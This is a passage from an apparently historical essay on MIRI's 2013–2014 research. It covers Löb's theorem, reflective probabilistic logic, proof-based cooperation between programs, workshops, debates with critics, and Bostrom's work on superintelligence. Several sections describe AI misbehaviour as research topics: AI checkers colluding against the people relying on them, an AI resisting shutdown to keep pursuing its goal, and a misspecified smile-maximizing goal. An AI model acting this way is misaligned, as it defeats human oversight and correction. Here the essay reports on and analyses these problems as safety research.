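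For any particular n, Peano Arithmetic can check mechanically that n does not encode such a proof, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that no number encodes such a proof, since that would mean proving ZFC consistent. This gap keeps Löb's theorem from producing a contradiction. All the theories in the sequence are sound as long as ZFC is consistent, which mathematicians generally assume. Each theory still proves something that the next one can't, but from some point on they all have the same strength by the usual measure.

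However, the guarantee covers only goals whose failure a single checkable counterexample would show. Fallenstein's example was "do not destroy the world", which fails if there is some time by which the world has been destroyed. A goal of eventually bringing something about does not qualify, because if it hasn't happened yet, it could still happen later. The method therefore suits prohibitions much better than it suits most of what people would want an AI to achieve.

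The mathematician Nik Weaver responded to the tiling paper in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). He described a way for one agent to accept another's judgment that a particular action was justified. Self-modification is harder because the first agent has to endorse every judgment the second might make. Weaver suggested letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. This makes the problem easier by removing some of the freedom to self-modify that caused it.

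Fallenstein had another approach, parametric polymorphism. According to a document in Open Philanthropy's files on MIRI, Fallenstein and Nate Soares presented it at a 2014 conference on artificial general intelligence, after peer review. A later MIRI paper took up the idea in HOL, a logic used by proof-checking software.

The obstacle still interested logicians a decade later. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) showed that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves, and proposed two replacements that avoid the problem. This suggests that MIRI had found a general difficulty in modeling agents that reflect on their own reasoning, though it doesn't establish that AI developers need to solve it.

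### A logic that knows its own probabilities, almost

The new logic from the November 2012 workshop dealt with a related problem. In 1936 Alfred Tarski published a proof that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain the sentence "this sentence is not true", which is true if it is false and false if it is true.

Logicians commonly respond either by defining truth for one language in a second, richer language or by accepting that some sentences are neither true nor false. The workshop's four participants found the second response unsatisfying. In the excerpt that MIRI published in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), they pointed out that it leaves many ordinary statements undefined, not only the paradoxical ones.

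Christiano's idea was to use probabilities in place of truth. The language has a symbol P for the probabilities that the system assigns to sentences, including sentences about P. Those probabilities have to satisfy a reflection condition for every sentence φ and all numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

So if the probability of φ really lies strictly between 0.6 and 0.7, the system is certain that it does.

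In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky illustrated this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." A system that knows it assigns exactly 29% should conclude that the sentence is true, and one that knows it assigns exactly 30% should conclude that it is false. Under the reflection condition, the system can assign 30% without knowing the exact figure. It is certain that its probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, but it gives about a 30% chance to the probability being slightly under 30% and a 70% chance to it being at or slightly over 30%. The sentence therefore has about a 30% chance of being true, which matches the probability the system assigned, so there is no contradiction. The drawback is that the system can describe its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not always exactly.

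The four authors still had to show that some assignment of probabilities meets the condition for all sentences at once. For any assignment P that obeys the ordinary laws of probability, let A(P) be the set of all assignments that obey those laws and give probability 1 to every statement of the form a < P(φ) < b that is true of P. P meets the reflection condition if it belongs to A(P).

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a P exists. Roughly, the theorem applies because mixing two lawful assignments gives another lawful one, mixing two members of any set A(P) gives another member of that set, none of these sets is empty, and the sets change without certain kinds of jump as P changes. In a simpler case of the same idea, a continuous curve that starts below a line and ends above it must cross the line somewhere, even if nobody can say where.

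Kakutani's theorem shows that a suitable P exists but gives no procedure for calculating it, so the result is not an algorithm. An AI would need to calculate at least some of its probabilities to act on them. Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle would not be resolved until someone had a computable version of the theory and had worked through how a self-modifying agent would use it.

Readers of the draft soon found weak points. One noticed that the main theorem was trivial as printed, and the authors traced this to a missing prime mark in the statement (the proof established the stronger result). Another reader showed that the reflection condition isn't enough for making decisions. In this reader's example, an agent can take a guaranteed payoff of 5 or an option that pays 10 unless a sentence G is true, in which case it pays nothing. The agent gives G a probability of 10%, so the second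 option looks worth 9. But one assignment of probabilities meets all the conditions and still leads the agent to take the 5. The agent is almost certain that it won't choose the second option, and the reflection condition barely constrains what it should expect in a case it considers almost impossible. Someone else who had tried to apply the theory to decisions reported similar trouble.

How the four researchers found the result is at least decent evidence for the workshop method. Christiano arrived with the basic idea, and the four of them spent the week proving that one version after another could not work. They found the version that seemed to work a day after the workshop was due to end.

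The 2013 logic lacked a method of calculation. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI later found a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, which they called logical induction. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, that a logical inductor gives each statement a price, as if it were a stock, and changes the prices as a slow process reveals more theorems. The prices must be set so that no trader with limited computing power and limited risk can make unlimited profits from them.

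Christiano also returned to self-trust in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which he co-wrote. The paper considers a system that estimates quantities from arguments that fall short of proof. It conjectures that such a system could plausibly trust itself, because Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to it.

### Two programs that cooperate

Löb's theorem was an obstacle for agents building successors, but it provided the solution to another problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets one more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But if both defect for this reason, each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would have got by cooperating.

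Now suppose that the players are programs, and each can read the other's source code before it chooses. Game theorists had known since the 1980s that this makes cooperation possible. For example, a program can cooperate if the other's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. But two such programs will defect against each other if their code differs in any detail. Each program could instead simulate the other, but then the simulated program would have to simulate the first, and so on without end.

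In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a program called FairBot, which looks for a proof in Peano Arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

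The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Call the two programs FairBot 1 and FairBot 2. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof of A, so □A → B. FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof of B, so □B → A. Both facts follow directly from the programs' code, and Peano Arithmetic can prove them.
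2. Suppose there is a proof of "A and B". Then there is a proof of A and a proof of B, so □A and □B are both true.
3. By step 1, □A gives B and □B gives A. So if there is a proof of "A and B", then A and B are both true.
4. Peano Arithmetic can prove everything in steps 2 and 3. It therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B), which is the premise of Löb's theorem with "A and B" in place of C.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves "A and B".
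6. Each FairBot can therefore find a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The programs cooperate when they find a proof and defect only when they don't. Löb's theorem shows that the proof exists, which rules out mutual defection. Without the theorem, mutual defection would look as consistent as mutual cooperation, because if neither program found a proof, both would defect and neither would have made a mistake.

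The theorem helps here because the FairBots need □C → C only when C is the statement that they cooperate. Their code makes that implication true, since a proof that they cooperate causes them to cooperate. The agent building a successor, by contrast, had to accept □C → C for every claim that an action would achieve its goal, whether or not the claim was true.

Barasz and colleagues credited this proof to Vladimir Slepnev, who had written it in an unpublished draft. They contributed a more general theory of such programs and showed that FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or look for proofs in different formal systems. Two members of the group also wrote software that checked the results.

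FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it would get a higher payoff by defecting. The paper's improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it also finds a proof in PA+1 that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots, but defects against programs that always cooperate. The researchers could not show that it was the best possible program, and they found several obstacles to defining "best" usefully here.

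FairBot as defined above has unlimited time to search for proofs, which no real program has. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch considered FairBots that search only proofs up to length k. If k is too small for them to complete any proof, they defect. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that they cooperate with each other once k is large enough. Levine lists it as an open problem to work out how large k must be for a specific proof system. Until someone does, it is hard to say whether the method is practical.

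This has been the most active of the three lines of work. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the theory of length-limited programs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It also settles the outcome of one match between two such programs that earlier researchers had left open. Some of its other results still depend on unanswered questions about the length of proofs. In a rival approach, each program simulates its opponent but sometimes acts without simulating, which ends the chain of simulations. According to Levine, supporters of this approach consider it more robust than searching for proofs.

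The newer work is also less favorable to cooperation between programs. Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation as a model of collusion, in which AI systems that are supposed to check one another work together against the people relying on them. In their experiments, programs with more information about each other could sustain more cooperation, which is a reason to limit what programs can learn about each other if their cooperation would be collusion.

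### The workshops

MIRI held five research workshops in 2013. Muehlhauser described them in MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the source of most figures below. The table includes the experimental 2012 workshop for comparison.

| Workshop | Participants | Length | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 4 | 1 week | Probabilistic logic |
| April 2013 | 12 | 3 weeks | Many open problems, with most progress on probabilistic logic, cooperation and parametric polymorphism |
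| July 2013 | 8 | 1 week | The Löbian obstacle and reasoning with limited logical knowledge |
| September 2013 | 11 | 1 week | Decision theory |
| November 2013 | 11 | 1 week | Same topics as July |
| December 2013 | 13 | 1 week | Same topics as July, leading to seven short reports |

Only five people stayed for the whole April workshop. FHI hosted the November 2013 workshop at Oxford, so the institute was helping with the mathematics even as MIRI made it a specialty.

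Three of the four workshops after April had more participants than the four to eight MIRI had planned for, so they may well have cost more than the expected $5,000 each. The review didn't include the actual costs.

Altogether 35 researchers took part, and seven other people came only for a first day. Fifteen of the 35 had PhDs, nine of them in mathematics, and three held university posts at the level of assistant professor or above. When MIRI asked first-time participants how happy they were that they had come, the median score was 8.5 out of 10, though this is little evidence about the quality of the research.

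Muehlhauser judged that MIRI had made about as much public progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in all its previous years combined. This is believable, partly because he counted only a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory, and three "somewhat technical" papers from those earlier years. He also claimed that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress between 2000 and 2012 if unpublished work counted, but outsiders could not check this.

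He wrote in his review that the workshop participants were bright, but almost all were under 30 and few had published much. More experienced researchers would have known more of the existing results and been better at writing papers for peer review. The workshops had also led to less independent research than he had hoped. Perhaps the most common complaint he heard from the top researchers MIRI wanted to work with was that its work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to follow without more effort than they were willing to make.

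The review also weakened MIRI's argument from April that mathematicians could help without sharing its concerns about AI. Muehlhauser still thought many people could contribute this way, but he had found that researchers who approached the problems only as mathematics could work all day on something closely related and produce nothing of "discernable value" to Friendly AI. The people who had made by far the most new progress were thinking explicitly about Friendly AI. By his account, MIRI had to attract mathematicians and also interest them in its purpose.

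### From workshops to a research agenda

Writing up results was slow. The tiling paper alone took about two months of researchers' time. At the December workshop, participants tried writing short, rough reports during the week and in the days just after it, while the ideas were fresh. Fallenstein's guide to the reports, *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, explains that earlier results had taken a long time to appear even as drafts. MIRI released all seven reports in *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013).

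MIRI later counted ten technical papers and reports for 2013, including these seven, and fourteen for 2014. The increase was larger than it looks, because the seven were unusually short. But the totals are rough. The fourteen include a series of blog posts, and the ten leave out the 2013 draft of the paper on cooperating programs, which MIRI had listed among its research for that year. One of the 2014 reports, released in December, described a result that Will Sawin and Abram Demski had found at the July 2013 workshop, so some of the work counted for 2014 was done in 2013.

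The workshops did succeed in recruiting researchers. According to MIRI's *Research Updates* (2014), it hired four researchers in early 2014. Two of them, Fallenstein and Soares, were hired for Friendly AI research and joined in April. Both had come through the workshops, and Soares had prepared for his by studying textbooks from a list on MIRI's website. Before these hires, Yudkowsky had been the only full-time technical researcher.

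MIRI held just one workshop in 2014, to leave its researchers more time for writing and recruiting. It also started MIRIx, a program for local groups to study its research problems. By the time MIRI reviewed the year, about 85 people had attended at least one MIRIx workshop. MIRI said its technical program had still grown less than planned, mostly because it lacked the staff to start new recruitment projects.

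In December 2014 MIRI published a technical research agenda, which gave newcomers an overview of the problems and the reasons for working on them. Its original title was *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, and it later appeared under the title that Soares and Fallenstein used in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. It covered six topics, four of which were about designing an agent that reliably pursues whatever goal it has:

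- realistic world-models, or how an agent can learn about a world that it is part of;
- decision theory, including the questions raised by programs that can read each other's code;
- logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that an agent has not yet proved or disproved;
- Vingean reflection, or how an agent can trust a successor that is smarter than itself and whose actions it therefore can't predict in detail.

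The other two topics were how to build agents that tolerate their designers' mistakes and how to specify what an agent should value. Work on the first included a paper on corrigibility with an Oxford co-author. The agenda concentrated on reliable design because its authors thought that area had the most questions researchers could already work on. The question of values, which the institute had started with in 2001, was one of the six topics.

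By 2019 MIRI's researchers were describing much of this work differently. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argued that most theories of rational action treat an agent as if it acted on its environment from outside. A real agent is a physical part of the world it is trying to understand, so it has to use a model smaller than that world and reason about itself as one more object within it. They called the paper an informal survey of obstacles to formalizing how such an agent should reason, which suggests that the central problems were still open five years after the agenda.

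## Objections raised in 2013 and the replies

MIRI defended its new direction in two long arguments in the second half of 2013. In the first, Wei Dai wanted MIRI to do more strategy research and to do it in public. In the second, three visitors mostly wanted different technical research, done by different people.

### Dai and Muehlhauser on LessWrong

The first argument took place in the comments under *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, which Dai had posted by November 2012. In the post, Dai worried that even a team set up only to find out whether Friendly AI was feasible might do harm. Its members could be overconfident, resist giving up after years of work, or leave and take dangerous knowledge to an AI project of their own.

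Muehlhauser joined the discussion much later. In one comment he listed Dai's posts on strategy, including *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* and *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*. Links back from those two posts date his comment to September 2, 2013, so the exchange was around then, about five months after MIRI published its strategy.

Muehlhauser asked whether Dai's question affected MIRI's immediate plans, since MIRI was still years away from recruiting a Friendly AI team. Dai thought it did, because the safeguards readers had suggested would at least double the cost of building a Friendly AI and slow the work relative to projects that ignored safety. He also thought that past attempts to solve philosophical problems gave a team little reason to trust a set of new philosophical ideas after a short time.

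Muehlhauser replied that he had always considered Friendly AI "super-hard". He saw only a slim chance that a nonprofit would build one before the rest of the world built advanced AI, and thought MIRI's value probably came from elsewhere. He added that Dai may have been arguing with Yudkowsky, who was more confident that MIRI should eventually try to build a Friendly AI itself. Dai accepted this, and the argument moved on to what MIRI should do in the meantime.

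### Could MIRI buy strategy research?

Dai complained that every workshop was about Friendly AI theory, while MIRI made "almost no efforts" to interest people in strategy. Muehlhauser replied that this was wrong: he had written strategic analyses and interviewed experts, MIRI had paid Shulman's salary for years, and most of its publications were about strategy. Dai conceded that he followed LessWrong more closely than MIRI's blog, where much of this work appeared. He asked why Muehlhauser didn't post it in both places, since the one piece Muehlhauser had cross-posted drew 11 comments on LessWrong and none on the blog.

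They found it harder to settle MIRI's April claim that good strategic research is difficult to buy. In the *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane* thread, Dai offered his own posts as a counterexample. He found it fairly easy to write down his strategic thoughts, and LessWrong readers tended to like the posts.

Muehlhauser had the impression that Yudkowsky, Shulman and Bostrom had already considered most of Dai's ideas, though he said only they could confirm this. He thought that they and a few others had picked most of the "low-hanging fruit" over the previous 15 years, so new insights took a lot of work. Bostrom's forthcoming book had taken many person-years, and Muehlhauser wasn't sure it contained any strategic insight new to insiders. He said that Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion and a related report by the researcher Katja Grace had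 also taken a lot of work, and that they contained no new insights, only a description of the much larger project that might produce some.

Muehlhauser and Dai meant different things by valuable research. Muehlhauser meant insights that would be new to the handful of people who had thought about the subject longest, while Dai meant research that anyone could read and criticize, and whose author would only need to catch up with what was already public. Muehlhauser's examples support his claim about the first kind but are little evidence about the second. Bostrom's book even weakens his case, because MIRI was counting on it to help newcomers catch up, and it could be very valuable for that purpose without containing anything new to insiders.

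Dai's evidence was also weak, since he was one unusually experienced volunteer and his case did not show that MIRI could find others like him. But Muehlhauser did agree that people could contribute in some areas without first rediscovering everything the experts knew. He also tried a less laborious way of writing by posting rough thoughts on how enhancing human intelligence might affect the prospects for Friendly AI. He later reported that the experiment seemed to have failed, though a reader replied that the post had been useful, and a single post is little evidence either way. Dai had the better argument about public research, while Muehlhauser was probably right that very few people could add to what the insiders knew.

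### Insights that outsiders could not check

Muehlhauser's reply raised another problem, which was that if insiders had considered Dai's ideas without writing them down, nobody else could tell whether they had considered them well. Muehlhauser said that strategy meetings at MIRI quickly reached arguments that people like Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for more than five years, but that he had not seen written down anywhere. Dai suggested that this was crazy, and argued that such knowledge wasn't even a very good guide for MIRI's own decisions, because no outsider could review it.

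Muehlhauser replied that Dai was "preaching to the choir", because Muehlhauser had been trying to get this material written up since he arrived in April 2011. He said that paying Yudkowsky and Shulman more would not make them write faster. MIRI had paid people to talk to them and write up notes, but this had mostly failed unless Muehlhauser did the writing himself, and he was busy running the organization. He added that the few other people with the skill, such as Nick Beckstead at FHI, already had valuable work to do.

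Muehlhauser gave some of these details after Dai quoted the April post's doubts about the value of more exposition and asked whether he was being consistent. Muehlhauser admitted that he wasn't and narrowed the post's claim to exposition that was easy to buy. In the same reply, he pointed out that the post counted writing up the insiders' existing ideas as exposition, not strategic research.

Dai was right about the drawbacks of only a few people knowing the ideas, and Muehlhauser hardly disputed them. Muehlhauser knew more about the remedies, since he had tried several. But his failed attempts also supported Dai's proposal. If Yudkowsky and Shulman were not going to write their arguments down, MIRI could encourage other people to work them out again, for example at workshops on strategy. MIRI's five research workshops in 2013 were all about its technical problems, so we cannot tell from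 them whether the method would also have worked for strategy.

### Could an almost-friendly AI be worse?

Muehlhauser asked Dai whether he wouldn't prefer an AI with 120 points of effort put into its safety to one with only 40. Dai was not sure that he would. An AI indifferent to people might turn everything into paperclips, a standard example of a pointless goal. An AI that its designers had almost succeeded in making friendly might do something much worse, such as maximize suffering. Dai reasoned that some of the worst goals an AI could have are very similar to the good ones, so a small mistake in aiming for a good goal could produce a terrible one.

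An earlier discussion had already persuaded Muehlhauser that extra effort could make an indifferent AI less likely but a malign one more likely, which undermines his comparison. He said the important questions were how much an attempt at Friendly AI would raise the chance of the worst outcome, and how much extra risk was acceptable in return. He expected work on Friendly AI to answer the first question better than any other research he could think of, though he suspected that discussing the details in public might be unwise.

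Dai had the stronger argument in principle, but it counts only weakly against the mathematics of 2013. A theorem about formal proof does not give any machine values that are nearly human. The danger arises when someone tries to build a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser suspected that Dai's real worry was that MIRI would become committed to trying, but he didn't believe that even Yudkowsky would go ahead if the evidence against it kept growing.

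Dai suggested a different kind of safety research, for a world that might have to use a not-quite-friendly AI to prevent something worse. Muehlhauser replied that this was not MIRI's focus, though Shulman had spent a lot of time on it. He added that he was "quite happy for FHI to be working on that kind of thing", at least to some degree. He was only approving of work that FHI might do and did not mention an arrangement between the institutes, although the remark sounds a little like a division of labor.

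### Could the mathematics speed up dangerous work?

Dai also feared that MIRI's recruiting would bring advanced AI closer. Someone attracted by a puzzle about Friendly AI might keep working on it after it turned out to be useful for AI in general. Or they might find they had to make AI more capable before they could solve the puzzle, and switch to that work instead. Their papers would then attract other people who cared only about the technical questions. If MIRI later decided the work was a mistake, Dai asked, "how do you get everyone to stop?"

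Muehlhauser had said earlier that a nonprofit was unlikely to speed up advanced AI meaningfully. This answers only part of the objection, because Dai was worried about everyone MIRI might draw in, not just its staff. Muehlhauser replied "Ok, gotcha" to the question about stopping and proposed that Dai discuss it with him and Yudkowsky when Dai was in town a few days later. Dai agreed, but warned that Yudkowsky was much better than he was at arguing in person.

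Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky made remarks in October that supported Dai's premise. Muehlhauser said that somebody would use knowledge about Friendly AI to build advanced AI. Yudkowsky estimated that specifying the goals was about 10% of the problem and that building the AI to an unusually rigorous standard was the remaining 90%. If so, much of what a successful program discovered could help someone who skipped specifying the goals.

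However, Dai gave no example of anyone who had gone from working on MIRI's mathematics to making AI more capable. Muehlhauser had little evidence for his side either. When Dai asked what strategic information the workshops had produced, he answered "Very little so far".

They never worked out exactly why they disagreed. Dai thought advanced AI was about equally likely to come from one project improving itself very quickly or from slower progress across many projects. He expected the first to end badly by default and the second to end in ruinous competition. This may explain why he put so much weight on strategy, since a method for keeping one self-improving AI stable would do little about competition among many.

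### The meeting of October 27, 2013

The second debate was a conversation on October 27 between Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and three visitors: Karnofsky, by then co-CEO of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The following January, MIRI (2014) published a 62-page transcript that it had edited and paraphrased, so the wording is not always exactly what people said.

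Karnofsky began by asking what MIRI was doing and why, and its two leaders gave different answers. According to MIRI's transcript (2014), Yudkowsky said that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem of Friendly AI and that he didn't expect this to change. MIRI's mission was therefore to "just go do it", which meant gathering people who could map out the theoretical problems and finding the money to pay them. He had little hope that handing a set of results to an AI project 30 years later would make the project safe, because it would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start.

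Muehlhauser agreed that someone had to start making technical progress, but said his reasons were "largely about other things". He repeated several that he had given on LessWrong, including the hope that the work would answer strategic questions. His example of such a question this time was how many possible AI designs close to Friendly AI would be worse than a paperclip maximizer. Dai had pressed him on nearly the same question in September.

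Because of this difference, an objection could refute one defense but not the other. If a small nonprofit had no chance of building a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's case would be much weaker, though he allowed that another sufficiently careful project might build one. Most of Muehlhauser's reasons would still hold.

Muehlhauser also said that he changed his mind about strategy and technical research at the start of 2013. In 2012 he had described Friendly AI research as the direction he had wanted since becoming director, so he had presumably not yet decided how much of that research should be technical. This makes it more likely that the planning from January to March settled something important.

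### Were mathematicians the right recruits?

Steinhardt thought that Muehlhauser's aim of attracting the most intelligent people was too simple, because people have different skills, and he wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best ones for this problem. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with Steinhardt and other researchers who worked on AI, and less with whichever academics happened to pay attention. He thought the problem was far too hard for a team trained by Yudkowsky, and that it needed a large academic field, comparable to string theory.

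Yudkowsky doubted that academics would make progress. Karnofsky agreed that they rarely choose problems by importance, but expected them to do well once something else got them interested. Yudkowsky thought they also lacked several other things, including the habit, common in computer security, of attacking your own ideas to see how they fail. He saw people invent theories of Friendly AI without ever doing this.

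Amodei objected that Yudkowsky's argument was circular, because all his examples of the missing skill came from Friendly AI, a field that hardly existed. Karnofsky thought people criticized their own ideas less in this area simply because they didn't take it seriously. Yudkowsky replied that he was more sure of what he had observed than of any explanation for it. He later said that self-criticism was perhaps the wrong description, and that he had just assumed from the start that the problem was too hard for his early ideas to work.

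The visitors made the stronger argument in this exchange. Casual remarks about a neglected problem are poor evidence of what good researchers would do after a year of work on it, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had no good theory of why others found it hard.

Amodei had a stronger practical argument, that MIRI could describe a problem in plain English, explain why it mattered, and leave academics to formalize it. Yudkowsky thought MIRI had to solve more than half of a problem before anyone else would take it up, and Steinhardt agreed that doing so would attract more people. The 2013 workshops partly supported Yudkowsky, since Muehlhauser found that participants who treated the problems purely as mathematics contributed little to Friendly AI. But if participants needed to care about the purpose of the work, it also made sense to explain that purpose to AI researchers, as the visitors wanted.

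Muehlhauser was puzzled by the suggestion that MIRI was not engaging with academia, because he considered such engagement a large part of his job. He saw a bigger disagreement over whether researchers could solve most of the problem in public or had to keep some of it secret. Karnofsky expected people to cooperate once they recognized a technology as dangerous, while Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to get useful action.

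Steinhardt returned to the subject in a conversation with Muehlhauser on January 21, 2014, which MIRI (2014) also published. He said differences in culture and communication might be a bigger obstacle for MIRI than the number of steps in its argument. He would start from the damage that badly engineered software can do and people's growing reliance on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted a similar piece, but said some people weren't excited about presenting the problem that way.

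### Did safety have to be built in from the start?

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser believed a safe AI would need a different design from the beginning. Muehlhauser compared it to autopilot software, which engineers design around guarantees about its behavior. He thought the quickest route to advanced AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning", which would offer no such guarantees.

Steinhardt described a sliding scale in which the more technical safety research people did, the later in development they could add safety to a system. Building safety in from the start would require the least technical work but much more outreach, because MIRI would have to persuade AI developers to adopt its approach.

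To test the claim, Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include a vision system as good as the human visual cortex if Google had built it with statistical methods that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky said that he was "basically happy" with this if the learning algorithm itself was well understood and the system only formed beliefs about the world. He was nervous about parts that chose actions, and especially about parts that changed the AI's own code. He also thought that developers could reuse pieces of an existing AI in a safe one, but probably couldn't make the whole AI safe afterward.

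His position was more moderate than it first sounded, because he required only the overall design and the parts that controlled decisions and self-modification to be safe from the start.

Karnofsky objected to the timing. He thought researchers would solve these problems much more easily once they had better AI to experiment on and to help them. He considered Friendly AI harder than Yudkowsky did, and put the odds of solving it without such tools at "basically zero". Yudkowsky answered that AI might advance too quickly to leave time for this, and that an AI able to help might not be safe to use. He thought an AI that had no goals and only answered questions would take 50 years longer to develop than a Friendly AI.

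Amodei believed people could make such a system safer by having it show its plans and reasoning. Yudkowsky expected the reasoning of a powerful AI to be too hard to follow, but he agreed that the problem would be easier than he thought if AI systems turned out to be naturally transparent. Amodei called transparency "the linchpin point". None of the participants could settle the disagreement in 2013, and MIRI's work on formal proof was not designed to settle it.

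### Proofs and statistics

Steinhardt thought that logic-based methods were unlikely to lead to human-level AI, and that statistical methods could be very robust. He asked why MIRI did not trust statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky replied that he did trust them, under the conditions they assumed. If a process had worked 1,000 times and the next trial was drawn from the same conditions, he would accept that it was very unlikely to fail. But he argued that an AI that became far more intelligent would no longer be acting under the same conditions.

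His example was an AI that makes people happy because it is trying to make them smile. As long as its only way to produce smiles is to make people happy, it passes every test. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the world with pictures of smiling faces. Steinhardt and Amodei thought that an AI with such a crude goal would be too badly made to become powerful. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could understand the difference between a smile and happiness, and that its programmers had misunderstood its goal because they inferred it from its past behavior.

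He gave a reason to expect this kind of error to last. An AI with a false belief can notice that its predictions fail and correct the mistake, but if one part of its goal is wrong, nothing it observes will contradict that part. This answers the charge that such an AI would have to be incompetent, although it doesn't show that developers would choose such a crude goal or fail to notice it.

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to reason about the outside world with probabilities, because he considered logic a poor fit for that. The AI would use something like proof only when it changed itself, because small risks add up over many changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each change has an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting the AI's goals. After 1,000 changes, the chance that its goals are still intact is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%.

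This is a good argument for wanting very reliable self-modification, and it is compatible with statistical learning elsewhere in the system. But it depends on the AI rewriting itself many times, and Steinhardt thought self-modification was only one of several useful ways of looking at AI. He also knew current machine learning better than Yudkowsky did. When Yudkowsky suggested neural networks had "lost", Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky then distinguished the newer networks from the older ones he had in mind.

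More damagingly, Yudkowsky conceded that the Löbian obstacle was not a big obstacle to AI and that it might never come up in a successful theory. He valued it because it was "crisp" enough for others to work on and offered a way to start studying how an agent reasons about itself. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times but had always thought he meant it was a small obstacle, not that it might be no obstacle at all.

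Beginning with a problem that people can work on is reasonable, but it meant that MIRI's progress on the obstacle was not in itself evidence of progress toward a safe AI. The benefit had to come from what researchers learned about self-modifying agents in general, and Yudkowsky accepted that they might learn nothing.

Steinhardt was more excited about another problem he had heard from Christiano, which was how an AI with unlimited computing power could find out what goals it was supposed to have. He noted that researchers were already training programs to infer drivers' goals from how they drove. Yudkowsky pointed out that those programs chose from a narrow range of goals that their designers had set in advance, and he doubted that commercial work would get as far as inferring human values.

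Near the end of their conversation, Yudkowsky proposed designing an AI that lets people shut it down. Steinhardt suggested a program that regularly checks an input and stops if it reads a 1. Yudkowsky replied that this missed the difficulty. An AI trying to build the tallest possible stack of blocks would have a reason to stop anyone from pressing the off button, since it can't add blocks once it is off. Steinhardt came to understand what Yudkowsky was asking for, but thought researchers should solve several other problems first.

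### FHI's place in the conversation

FHI appears by name only once in the transcript, when Muehlhauser explained why he had moved to technical research. He repeated his point that "other groups like CFAR and CEA and FHI" were now doing MIRI's earlier kinds of work, and nobody asked him about it. Yudkowsky wanted to leave as much community-building as possible to CFAR, but did not mention FHI or say that anyone had taken over strategy.

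Bostrom came up twice, and both times people at one institute were using or helping with the other's work. Muehlhauser was starting a reading group on the nearly complete draft of *Superintelligence* and getting some workshop participants to join so that they would also think about strategy. Yudkowsky recalled that Bostrom had contacted him while writing a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI. Yudkowsky had come up with the example of a bank's neural network that rejects black applicants even though it is not allowed to consider race.

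The visitors questioned MIRI's choice of mathematics at length but did not ask whether Oxford could take over strategy research. They wanted MIRI to do different technical work, so the question may not have interested them, and the published text does not include everything they said. But if MIRI and FHI had agreed to divide the research, Karnofsky's opening question about what MIRI was working on and why would have been a natural time to mention it.

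## Strategy and forecasting work at Oxford and Berkeley, 2013–2014

In 2013 and 2014 both institutes studied how and when advanced AI might arrive, and they often asked the same questions. FHI's best-known work was Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a survey of experts that he ran with Vincent Müller, a philosopher at FHI. MIRI's best-known work was a long report by Yudkowsky, data collected by the visiting researcher Katja Grace, and shorter essays, many by Muehlhauser.

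### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. He uses the word for any intellect that greatly outperforms people in almost every field. Most of the book is about what would happen if people built such a machine and how they could keep control of it.

He pays a lot of attention to the speed of the "takeoff", the period between the first machine with roughly human-level general intelligence and the first superintelligence. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In a slow takeoff, governments could debate what to do and try out policies. In a fast one, people would have to rely on whatever they had prepared beforehand. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was less likely than the other two, and he analyzed the problem with a simple equation:

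rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

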